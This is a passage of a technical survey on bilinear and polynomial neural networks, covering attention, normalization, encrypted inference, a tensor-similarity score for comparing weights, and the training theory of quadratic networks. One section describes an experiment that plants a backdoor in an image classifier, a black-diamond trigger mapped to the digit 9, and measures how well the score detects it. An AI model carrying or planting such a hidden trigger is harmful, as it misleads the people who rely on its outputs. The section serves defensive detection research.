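Here qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and the second pair uses its own matrices. The head then adds up the value vectors vⱼ with these weights. (The name isn't settled: Dborin, in *Tensor Network Attention*, uses it for attention that keeps the softmax.)

Each score contains one factor from xᵢ and one from xⱼ, so the product of two scores has degree 4. The value vector adds another factor from xⱼ, which makes the output a polynomial of degree 5. Common ways of handling word order don't change the degree. Rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys by fixed angles, and a causal mask multiplies the attention weights on later tokens by zero.

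The degree grows quickly with depth. Two layers of bilinear attention have degree 25. A block with bilinear attention followed by a bilinear MLP has degree 10, so twelve blocks have degree 10¹². Like a stack of bilinear layers, such a model is manageable only in factored form.

A softmax turns a head's output into a weighted average of value vectors, because its weights are positive and sum to one. Bilinear attention weights have no fixed sum and can be negative, in which case the head subtracts the value vector. Using the same queries and keys twice squares each score, which prevents negative weights. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes this squared version as the simplest option and bilinear attention as slightly more expressive. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) points out that any even power keeps the weights nonnegative,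 so dividing them by their sum gives a probability distribution. However, that division would make the attention non-polynomial again.

Products also make it harder to pick out one token from many. Suppose one relevant token has score 10 and 1,000 irrelevant ones have score 1. The relevant token gets 89% of the total weight with a softmax, but only 9% with squared scores. A model can compensate by learning scores for irrelevant tokens that are much closer to zero than a softmax would require.

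### Rank and computing cost

The limits and the main advantage of bilinear attention both follow from one identity:

(q·k)(q′·k′) = (q ⊗ q′)·(k ⊗ k′)

For vectors with d entries, q ⊗ q′ lists all d² products of an entry of q and an entry of q′. For example, let q = (1, 2), q′ = (3, 1), k = (1, 1) and k′ = (2, 1). The two scores are q · k = 3 and q′ · k′ = 7, and their product is 21. The dot product of q ⊗ q′ = (3, 1, 6, 2) and k ⊗ k′ = (2, 1, 2, 1) is also 21.

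Each attention weight is therefore a dot product of two vectors with d² entries, so the matrix of weights has rank at most d². A softmax attention matrix can have rank n, the number of tokens. The d² limit applies to the whole matrix only before masking, because a causal mask makes the matrix triangular, and a triangular matrix with a nonzero diagonal always has full rank. With the mask, if we split the sequence at any point, the block of weights with which positions after the split attend to those before it still has rank at most d².

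The rank limit has no effect on short texts. In the two-layer attention model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained on The Pile, each head has dimension 32, which allows a rank of up to 1,024, but the model processes only 512 tokens at a time, too few to reach that limit. Its results therefore don't show how much the limit would matter in longer texts.

The identity also allows the computation to grow linearly with length. Since the query factor is the same for every earlier token, we can take it outside the sum:

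outputᵢ = (qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ (kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ)vⱼᵀ over j ≤ i

For each new token, the model adds one term to the d² × d matrix S and reads the result with the query, without revisiting earlier tokens. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) gives the same kind of recurrence for any attention whose weights are dot products of finite feature vectors. Softmax doesn't allow this recurrence because the exponential of a dot product can't be written exactly as a dot product of finite feature vectors.

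Updating and reading S each take d³ multiplications per token, or 2nd³ in total. Softmax attention takes n²d to compute the scores and another n²d to combine the values. The two costs are equal when

2nd³ = 2n²d, or n = d²

For a head dimension of 128, the break-even length is 16,384 tokens. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* gives 1,600 for the same head dimension, which is probably a factor-of-ten error, since in its own derivation the linear form's computation grows linearly with the length and cubically with the head dimension. If the softmax computation skips the masked half of the matrix, the break-even length rises to 32,768. At a million tokens, the linear form needs about 61 times fewer multiplications than full softmax attention, or about 31 times fewer if the softmax skips the masked half.

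S also takes a lot of memory. At this head dimension, it holds 2.1 million numbers per head, as many as ordinary attention stores in keys and values for 8,192 tokens.

### Evidence from power attention

Researchers have also replaced the exponential with powers to make attention more efficient on long texts. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) studies power attention, which raises each score to the power p. With p = 2, it is the squared version of bilinear attention. Higher powers give more weight to the largest scores but require many more features. At a head dimension of 64, the state is about 32 times as large as that of plain linear attention for p = 2, 700 times for p = 3 and 12,000 times for p = 4.

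*PolySketchFormer* (2023) reports that polynomial attention of degree 4 or higher matches the quality of softmax attention, which suggests that degree 2 may be too weak. Exact polynomial attention ran out of memory on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, so *PolySketchFormer* approximates it with shorter feature vectors. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) learns such an approximation, and describes an earlier model, BASED, that gets strong results with degree 2. But BASED also uses attention over a sliding window of nearby tokens, so its results don't show that degree 2 is enough alone.

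Attention weights apparently don't have to form a probability distribution. *Rethinking Attention* (2024) argues that softmax works because it controls the overall size of the attention matrix. Suitably scaled polynomial functions matched softmax and sometimes beat it across several applications. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) kept the exponential but replaced division by the sum with a vector norm. In models of about 300 million parameters, the loss with this change stayed close to that of ordinary softmax attention.

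Many of these models still normalize by division. *PolySketchFormer* normalizes the queries and keys and then divides by the sum of the weights, which can come close to zero. Riggs says in the comments on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that its bilinear-attention models, which have about 500 million parameters, also normalize queries and keys, and acknowledges that this part is not a tensor network. So there is stronger evidence that a model can do without exponentials than that it can do without division. Dividing by the length of a query only rescales the head's whole output at that position, but dividing by the length of each key changes the relative weights of different tokens.

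### Whether RMSNorm is a tensor network

Normalization matters more in a bilinear model because products amplify differences in size. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries. Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can fold the learned constants and the subtraction into neighbouring weight matrices, so only the division remains.

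This division makes every direction affect every other. For simplicity, we divide here by the vector's length, which differs from s only by a constant factor. The vector (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), while (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the next layer computes only the square of the first entry, its output falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the first entry was 3 both times and no weight connects the second entry to the output.

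In the same comments, Riggs says that RMSNorm "can be treated as a tensor network as well", but leaves the explanation to forthcoming work. For a plain stack of bilinear layers without biases, this is easy to show. Dividing the input of a layer f by s divides its output by s²:

f(x/s) = f(x)/s²

The next normalization removes this factor, so normalizing between layers changes the scale of the final output but not its direction.

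A residual stream complicates matters because it adds the layer's output to its input:

y = x + f(x)/s²

The relative weight of the two terms now depends on s. Suppose x and f(x) have equal length when s is 1. Multiplying x by 4 makes it four times as long as the layer's contribution, which stays the same. Without normalization, the contribution would grow 16-fold and be four times as long as the scaled x. Riggs's post also claims that the circuits in a tensor network don't change with the scale of the input. This is true of a plain stack without biases, but not of this residual block, with or without normalization.

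We can still rescue part of the claim. The square of s is the average of the squared entries, which is a quadratic polynomial. Multiplying y by it gives

s²y = s²x + f(x)

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree 3. The next normalization removes the overall scale, so the next layer receives the same input as it would if the residual stream contained this polynomial. We can repeat this argument to write the final residual stream as a polynomial divided by a single number. In this sense, a residual stack of bias-free bilinear MLPs with RMSNorm is a tensor network up to scale.

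However, it's larger than and different from the polynomial without normalization. Its degree can reach 3ᴸ after L layers instead of 2ᴸ, or 531,441 instead of 4,096 for 12 layers. Many of its terms come from the normalization rather than from anything the layers learned.

The argument also fails for common additions to the architecture. In a layer with biases, normalizing the input divides what Pearce and colleagues call the interaction term by s² and the linear term by s, while the constant term stays the same. The product (x₁ + 3)(x₂ + 2), for instance, becomes

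x₁x₂/s² + (2x₁ + 3x₂)/s + 6

Multiplying by s² would leave a factor of s on the linear term, and s contains a square root, so it is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention has the same problem because it uses the vector at position j three times, which gives a factor of 1/sⱼ³. This factor also varies with j, so we can't take it outside the sum.

### Folding an average into the weights

The simplest way to remove the division is to replace s with a constant. In their χ-nets, Dooms and colleagues divide by a single average norm, as batch normalization does, instead of a different norm for each input. After training, they fold this average into a neighbouring matrix. The resulting network is exactly polynomial and has no normalization step.

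This worked for image classifiers with up to four layers, but an average can't correct inputs whose size is far from typical. In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) tried ordinary batch normalization in transformers with a replacement for softmax. Their image models were unstable and performed poorly without additional normalization, and their language models didn't converge. They didn't test χ-nets or bilinear MLPs, but their results cast doubt on using the same approach in a bilinear language model.

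### Removing normalization by fine-tuning

Heimersheim instead started with GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model already trained with LayerNorm. Replacing every s with an average all at once irreparably broke the model, so he replaced the normalization layers one at a time and fine-tuned the model between steps. The first position and the tokens that separate documents needed their own constants at first, because their vectors were much larger than the rest.

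Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. On web text, the resulting model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

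Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a penalty that kept vector sizes similar across positions. The table compares the resulting models' loss on web text with that of models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
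|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The largest model also failed badly on a few texts from The Pile, where Baroni and colleagues say it was highly overconfident. These texts raised its average loss on the dataset to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but its median loss was only slightly higher, at 1.09 instead of 1.01. LayerNorm may therefore contribute little on typical text but prevent very large errors on unusual inputs.

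A bilinear transformer might be harder to stabilise without normalization than GPT-2, because the outputs of bilinear layers grow with the square of the input. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 doesn't make it polynomial, because its softmax and activation functions remain.

Dynamic Tanh (DyT), a replacement for LayerNorm that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies tanh(αx) to each entry separately. This avoids LayerNorm's division, but tanh is not a polynomial, so a network that uses DyT isn't one either. Baroni and colleagues object that DyT is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

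### Keeping the scale as a number

Another option is to keep normalization and record the value of s at each position, much as Sharkey takes the attention weights as given. A bias-free layer's output along a chosen direction is then xᵀQx/s². Dividing by s² doesn't change the eigenvectors of Q or each one's share of the output. This option requires no change to the model, but the model has to be run to get s.

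The method can be inaccurate for predicting the effect of removing part of the model, because the removal changes s. Baroni and colleagues measured this error at the last normalization layer of GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit using the recorded scale, then compared it with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average effect, compared with zero in the model without LayerNorm.

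Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues keep only one such number for the whole sequence. Their attention model has no normalization between layers. Just before the unembedding, it divides the vectors at all positions by the root mean square of the vector at the first position. Because of the causal mask, that vector depends only on the first token, so the logits are exactly polynomial once we fix that token. The division changes how confident the prediction is, but not which token has the highest logit. Nothing controls the size of vectors between layers, and they tested only two layers, so we don't know whether a deep model could train this way.

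### Transformers for encrypted data

Cryptographers have a separate reason to build polynomial transformers. Homomorphic encryption lets a company run its model on a customer's text without decrypting it. Common schemes can only add and multiply encrypted numbers, so every operation in the model has to be a polynomial. Long chains of multiplications also take a lot of computation, so low-degree polynomials are more practical.

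An early attempt, *THE-X* (2022), trained a small network on random scores between −3 and 3 to imitate the division in the softmax. Zimerman and colleagues then introduced what they describe as the first polynomial transformer. They replaced the softmax with a function applied to each score separately and scaled the result by a factor that depends only on the length of the text. Training was unstable when they used x² or higher-degree polynomials for this function from the start, so they trained with ordinary activation functions first and converted them to polynomials in a second stage of training.

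This seems to conflict with the successful training of bilinear-attention models. Query-key normalization may explain the difference, since it limits the size of the scores in Riggs's larger models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained models without it, but only ones with two layers.

Zimerman and colleagues also had difficulty with normalization. In their trained language models, the variance that LayerNorm divides by ranged from 1 to 10⁹, and no practical polynomial approximates an inverse square root well over that range. They added a penalty on large variances, which narrowed the range enough for an approximation to work. Their language model had 100 million parameters, according to *Power-Softmax* (2024), which scales up this approach with a different substitute for the softmax.

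More recent work tries to stay closer to the original softmax. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) rewrites it to avoid encrypted division, and reports accuracy close to that of the exact function in image transformers and a large language model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) uses an identity that doubles the scores. If pᵢ are the softmax weights for some scores, the weights for scores twice as large are

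pᵢ² / Σⱼ pⱼ²

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, become 0.69 and 0.31. The method starts with scaled-down scores, which are easier to approximate, and repeats this step until they reach their original size. Each step needs a polynomial that approximates an inverse square root. To keep the polynomial's degree low, the implementation measures the range of inputs at each layer and step and adds a safety margin.

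These systems show that polynomials can approximate a standard transformer closely enough to be useful, but they don't make its weights much easier to read. Approximating a softmax this way takes a long chain of multiplications, whereas bilinear attention is a polynomial of only degree 5. The approximation also holds only within the measured range. Outside it, the polynomial can differ greatly from the function it replaces, so its coefficients can't support claims about how the original model behaves on every possible input.

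## Comparing whole networks by their weights

Researchers often need to know whether two sets of weights compute the same function, for example to check that a simplified network matches the original or to find out when a network changed during training. For bilinear networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a score called tensor similarity, which they calculate from the weights without running either network on data.

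### Why simpler comparisons fail

The most obvious method is to treat each weight matrix as a long list of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose a bilinear layer has

W = V = P = [ 1  0 ; 0  1 ]

so that its outputs are x₁² and x₂². Swapping the two hidden units turns all three matrices into [ 0  1 ; 1  0 ] and leaves the function unchanged. The cosine similarity between the old and new versions of each matrix is nevertheless zero.

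The score can also be too high. Suppose a layer computes

(10x₁)(10x₂) − (10x₂)(10x₁) + x₁²

The first two hidden units cancel, so the output is x₁². Changing the third unit to x₂² changes the output to x₂², but the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 200/201, or 0.995, for both W and V, and P doesn't change.

One could pair up the hidden units before comparing them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this for networks in general, averaging the distance between optimally matched neurons. Matching is most promising when reordering the units is almost the only change that preserves the function. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this condition holds for networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function of high enough degree, where the only other such changes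 are removing inactive neurons and merging duplicates. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) extends the result to deep networks without biases, for almost all such activation functions. These theorems don't cover squaring, because its degree is too low, and in a bilinear layer one can also replace a group of hidden units with a rotated group that has the same sum.

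Comparing outputs on a dataset avoids the ambiguity in the weights, but misses any difference that doesn't affect the outputs on that dataset. For example, x₁² and x₁² + 5x₂² agree on every input where x₂ is zero. If x₂ is nonzero only when a backdoor's trigger is present, an ordinary test set won't reveal the difference, because none of its inputs will contain the trigger.

### How tensor similarity works

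A network whose outputs are polynomials of degree n has a global tensor with one output index and n input indices. The inner product ⟨A, B⟩ of two such tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Tensor similarity divides it by the tensors' norms:

similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

This is still a cosine similarity, but it compares the coefficients that the weights produce together instead of comparing W, V and P separately. Reordering or rescaling hidden units doesn't change it. The similarity is 1 exactly when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, so doubling all of a classifier's output scores doesn't change it either, even though the predictions become more confident.

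The comparison must still account for the order of the inputs. For a quadratic function, symmetrisation splits the coefficient of x₁x₂ between two entries of a matrix. At degree n, it averages the tensor over all n! orders of the input indices. For instance, if a cubic network stores the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ as a single entry of 1, symmetrisation replaces it with six entries of ⅙.

A symmetric tensor and its polynomial determine each other. We can recover the entry T₁₂₃ of a cubic tensor from the values of its polynomial q, using inputs eᵢ that have a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere:

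T₁₂₃ = ⅙[q(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) − q(e₁ + e₂) − q(e₁ + e₃) − q(e₂ + e₃) + q(e₁) + q(e₂) + q(e₃)]

Similar formulas, known as polarisation, work for every entry and every degree. Appending a constant 1 to the input extends them to polynomials with lower-degree terms. For a single layer, tensor similarity is therefore 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor.

For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer but not the global tensor, then compute the inner product recursively, one layer at a time. A score of 1 still means that the functions match up to scale, but equal functions can score below 1 because the global tensor is not symmetrised.

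The similarity can be low even when two networks agree on every input. In an example from Usevich and colleagues, the outputs are (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One version of the network computes the second output as a single square, and the other computes it as (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)². Working through the recursion gives a similarity of 0 for this output and 0.41 for the whole network.

### The link to Gaussian inputs

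The earlier formula for truncation errors came from a link that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues established between weights and average outputs. It holds for any symmetric matrix A when the inputs are standard Gaussian, meaning that their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

E[(xᵀAx)²] = 2‖A‖² + (tr A)²

To derive this, we measure x along the eigenvectors of A. The new coordinates zᵢ are also independent standard Gaussian numbers, because the distribution looks the same from every direction. The output is then Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ², and its square is

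Σᵢ λᵢ²zᵢ⁴ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢλⱼzᵢ²zⱼ²

The average of zᵢ⁴ is 3, and the average of zᵢ²zⱼ² is 1 when i and j differ. The mean is therefore 3Σλᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢλⱼ, which equals 2Σλᵢ² + (Σλᵢ)². The sum of the squared eigenvalues is ‖A‖², and the sum of the eigenvalues is tr A.

Applying the formula to A + B and A − B and subtracting the results gives the version for two layers:

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + (tr A)(tr B)

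For example, let

A = [ 2  1 ; 1  0 ] and B = [ 0  1 ; 1  2 ]

which represent 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². Both matrices have a squared norm of 6 and a trace of 2, so each output has a mean square of 2 × 6 + 2² = 16. The inner product of the matrices is 2, so the average product of the outputs is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. Tensor similarity is 2/6, or 0.33, while the similarity of the outputs on Gaussian inputs is 8/16, or 0.5.

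The trace terms cause this difference, and they can become very large in high dimensions. Suppose two layers with 512 inputs have the matrices 0.1I + D₁ and 0.1I + D₂, where I is the identity matrix and D₁ and D₂ have norm 5, zero trace and an inner product of zero. Their tensor similarity is 0.17, but the Gaussian version is 0.98. The shared part, 0.1‖x‖², is nearly constant for Gaussian inputs of this size and so large that the differences between D₁ and D₂ barely affect the Gaussian score.

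For higher degrees, the formula adds terms that sum over pairs of a tensor's own indices, as the trace does for a matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use these terms to define a second score, the Gaussian metric. It depends only on the networks' outputs, so the two versions of the network from Usevich and colleagues would count as equal. However, the formula needs fully symmetrised tensors, which are too large to build for most deep networks.

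### Forgetting and relearning a digit

Most of the experiments follow one network through training and compare every saved checkpoint with every other. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single-layer bilinear classifier on house-number images of the digits 0 to 4, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They later removed the 9s and finally put them back. As a control, they also continued training for one stage on unchanged data.

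When a class is removed from a network's training data, the network tends to lose the ability to recognise it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Tensor similarity fell sharply when the 9s were removed and recovered when they were put back. Similarity between outputs and cosine similarity between weight matrices changed much less.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then compared only the slice of the tensor that produces the score for 9. Checkpoints from stages with 9s in the training data, including the control, formed one group, and those from stages without 9s formed another that was nearly orthogonal to it. The slices for the other digits changed little when the 9s were removed, so the comparison correctly showed which output had changed.

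They also tested whether the result depended on one training run. They trained another network from a different random start on different images, then took the difference between its tensors before and after it learned 9s. The first network's similarity to this difference rose when its own training data included 9s and fell when it didn't. They didn't need to match hidden units between the two networks, because the tensors share the same input and output coordinates.

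### Checkpoints of a modular-addition network

The network that adds numbers modulo 113 was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like Gromov's networks, it memorised these pairs before it learned a general solution based on waves. Its checkpoints formed three blocks of high similarity, corresponding to the random start, memorisation and the final solution. Tensor similarity also tracked changes in the network's frequencies after it had stopped memorising.

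Some of the changes that tensor similarity detects in this task can't affect an answer. Without biases, the quadratic function for each answer has 25,651 coefficients. 12,656 of these multiply two different entries of the same one-hot vector, at least one of which is always zero. Two networks could therefore give identical answers to every valid sum and still have quite different tensors.

### A planted backdoor

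For the backdoor test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues fine-tuned a house-number classifier on data that included poisoned images, each with a black diamond in the top right corner and the label 9. The attack succeeded on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%.

They measured how clearly each score separated the checkpoints from before and after the attack. This separation is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average between checkpoints on opposite sides.

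| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. The figure of 0.43 also depends on knowing that the attack targets the digit 9. An investigator who didn't know this could compare all ten slices, although the backdoor also affected the slice for 4.

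A score related to Gaussian noise can reveal this backdoor even though noise almost never contains a black diamond. Any change to a quadratic function's coefficients alters its value on almost every possible input, though the effect on clean images may be small. A ReLU network can confine a change to one region of the input space, so its behaviour elsewhere may show no sign of the change.

The test compares checkpoints from before and after a known attack, so it doesn't show that tensor similarity can find a backdoor in a single unfamiliar model. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no earlier version to compare it with. A clean model trained separately could serve as a reference, but it would also differ for harmless reasons. The score is better suited to a developer who keeps checkpoints and wants to know whether fine-tuning changed more than the test results suggest. The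 developer would still need to know how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the score.

### A small language model

The last experiment compared checkpoints of the two-layer model with bilinear attention, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. Tensor similarity divided training into several blocks with sharp transitions between them. The other four measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

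One test of whether the model was still changing was how well it predicted the last token of short sequences common in the training data. These n-gram scores kept changing during most of training, which suggests that the other measures missed some of the changes. However, the experiment didn't establish what changed at each transition.

One of the four other measures, which compared outputs on Gaussian inputs, showed little change after the early checkpoints. This is surprising because tensor similarity is meant to reflect behaviour on such inputs. Large trace terms could explain the disagreement, since they can hide differences, as in the example with 512 inputs. Alternatively, some transitions may be changes in how the layers divide the computation, which can lower the score without changing the function. The blocks therefore show that the weights changed, but they are weaker evidence that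 the model's behaviour changed.

### Gaussian inputs and real data

Tensor similarity requires no dataset, but it depends on a choice about which inputs matter. Gaussian inputs vary equally in all directions, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values, and most combinations of tokens never occur in the text language models process. Two models could behave the same on ordinary text and get a low score because they respond differently to random strings. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept this because they want the score to cover unusual inputs.

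They tested how much the choice matters on a toy task, in which single-layer networks had to find the second-largest of four numbers. The numbers came from nine different distributions, with five networks for each. Tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of the distributions. For six of them, though, the networks' accuracy was only about 50% or less. A bias-free layer gives the same answer for x and −x, but the second-largest number in x is the third-largest in −x, so the layer can't be right for both.

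The exception was a distribution in which the last number was always −10, and there the correlation fell to 0.61. The last number was almost never the right answer, so many of the weights had little influence on the result. Large models may resemble this case more than the other eight, because real data leaves many directions almost unused.

For a single layer, one could adapt the score to a dataset by replacing each interaction matrix A with C^½AC^½, the same correction as for eigenvalues. But this would give less weight to rare directions, where a backdoor's trigger is likely to be.

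The Gaussian metric also has a problem with high-degree polynomials, because rare large inputs dominate the comparison. The functions x² + 0.01x⁸ and x² − 0.01x⁸ differ by at most 0.02 when x is between −1 and 1, but their Gaussian similarity is −0.97, because for a standard Gaussian input the average of x⁴ is 3 while the average of x¹⁶ is about two million. If we instead append a constant 1 to the input and compare the fully symmetrised tensors without trace terms, the similarity is 0.99. The gap between the two scores matters most for deep networks, whose polynomials have very high degrees.

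### From detecting a change to locating it

A low score shows that two tensors differ, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Slices can narrow the search to certain outputs, as they did for the digit 9. In a single-layer classifier, one could then subtract the old interaction matrix for that output from the new one and draw the leading eigenvectors of the difference as images. For the backdoor, one of these images might show the diamond.

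This is harder in a deep network because the change could involve several layers at once. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose comparing individual paths, which could help. This would extend Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention-only models to models with bilinear MLPs.

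## How networks with quadratic activations learn

Weight-based analysis begins with trained weights, but the theory of training helps to explain why a trained interaction matrix might have only a few large eigenvalues. Most of this theory concerns a simpler network than a bilinear layer, with one layer of squared hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = Wᵀdiag(a)W

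S is the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer in which V equals W. The network's function depends only on S, but gradient descent can change S only by adjusting W and a. Training the network is therefore a matrix factorisation problem.

The output is a linear function of the entries of S, so the squared loss (xᵀSx − y)² is convex in S. A convex loss has no bad local minima, because any point with zero slope is a global minimum. But the loss isn't convex in W. Suppose the network has one input and one hidden unit with output weight 1, and the target is x². Both w = 1 and w = −1 fit the target perfectly, but their average, w = 0, gives an output of zero.

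*Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) gives two reasons for studying such a simplified network. Squaring is a second-order approximation to other activation functions, and stacked layers with quadratic activations can approximate deeper networks with sigmoid activations.

### Local minima in wide networks

At a bad local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although better weights exist elsewhere. At a saddle point the slope is also zero, but some small change lowers the loss. A saddle point is strict if the loss curves downwards in some direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost never settles at one. A spurious valley is a region of weights from which every path to a global minimum raises the loss somewhere along the way.

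Several theorems show that wide networks avoid some of these problems. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, trained only W, keeping fixed output weights of both signs. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, set every output weight to 1 and allowed other loss functions. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, trained both layers. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, also trained both layers but needed fewer hidden units. The table gives their conditions for a network with d inputs and one output. None of the four results restricts the training data.

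| Work | Output weights | Loss | Hidden units | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | Fixed, at least d of each sign | Squared | 2d or more | No bad local minima, all saddles strict |
| Du and Lee | Fixed at 1 | Smooth and convex, with weight decay | d or more | No bad local minima, all saddles strict |
| Venturi and colleagues | Trained | Squared | 2d + 1 or more | No spurious valleys |
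| Arjevani and colleagues | Trained | Smooth and convex | d or more | No spurious valleys |

A global minimum is only the best function the network can express. In Du and Lee's network, every output weight is 1, so S can't have negative eigenvalues and the network can't represent a function such as −x₁².

Du and Lee also cover narrower networks trained on few examples. For a network with k hidden units and n training examples, adding an arbitrarily small random term to the loss removes the bad local minima if k(k + 1)/2 > n. For 10,000 examples, 141 hidden units are enough, even with 512-dimensional inputs.

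### A proof for d hidden units

We can prove Du and Lee's main result in a few steps. Their output weights are all 1, so S = WᵀW. Let G be the gradient of the data loss with respect to S, and let H = G + (λ/2)I, where the second term comes from weight decay of strength λ. Because the loss is convex in S, a matrix S without negative eigenvalues is a global minimum if it meets two conditions:

1. HS = 0
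2. H has no negative eigenvalues

The gradient with respect to W is 2WH. It is zero at a local minimum, so WH = 0, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives the first condition.

For the second condition, suppose first that W has rank d. Then WH = 0 is possible only if H = 0, and the condition holds. Otherwise W has a lower rank than its number of hidden units, so there is a vector u of length 1 with uᵀW = 0. For any vector z, we can change W to W + t·uzᵀ, where t is a small number. The terms proportional to t cancel, and S becomes

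S + t²zzᵀ

The loss changes by t²(zᵀHz) plus much smaller terms. At a local minimum this change can't be negative for any z, so H has no negative eigenvalues. If zᵀHz is negative for some z, the loss curves downwards in that direction and the point is a strict saddle.

The proof works because, unless W already has full rank, a wide network can add a small multiple of any new square (z·x)² without changing the rest of S.

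### When training can still fail

A network with too few hidden units can get stuck on the wrong eigenvector. Suppose the target is 2x₁² − x₂², the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the network has a single squared unit with a trainable output weight. Arjevani and colleagues show how to find every nonzero solution at which the slope is zero. With r hidden units, each solution of rank r keeps r of the target's eigenvectors and adds a constant to their eigenvalues. Here there are two such solutions, and both are local minima:

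| Solution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| (5/3)x₁² | 2.67 |
| −(1/3)x₂² | 10.67 |

Any path from the second solution to the first has to change the sign of the output weight. When that weight passes through zero, the network outputs zero for every input and the error rises to 11. Venturi and colleagues prove more generally that with fewer hidden units than inputs, some data distributions produce arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. For ReLU networks, such distributions exist at any width.

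Even a wide network can have bad local minima if training adjusts the output weights. In an example from Arjevani and colleagues, the target is positive for every nonzero input, all the output weights are negative, and W = 0. Any small change to W makes the output negative and increases the error. Changing the signs of the output weights while W is zero would open a path to the solution, but doing so does not change the loss, so gradient descent does not move in that direction.

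Networks that start elsewhere can also get stuck this way. When gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the quantity aᵢ² − ½‖wᵢ‖² stays constant for each hidden unit. If it starts positive, aᵢ can never reach zero, so its sign can't change. A network that starts this way with the wrong signs will never fit the target, however many hidden units it has.

These theorems give sufficient widths, but training often succeeds with narrower networks. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained squared networks with 10 inputs on 100 examples. Gradient descent became more likely to reach a global minimum from every start as the number of weights in W grew beyond the number of examples. That happens at about 10 hidden units, while their theorem requires 20.

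### Fitting the coefficients without gradient descent

Since the loss is convex in S, one could also fit the coefficients of S directly by linear regression. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, use this method to show that squared networks of any fixed depth are learnable in polynomial time. They call the resulting algorithms impractical, since a network with three squared layers and 512 inputs has about 10¹⁷ coefficients per output.

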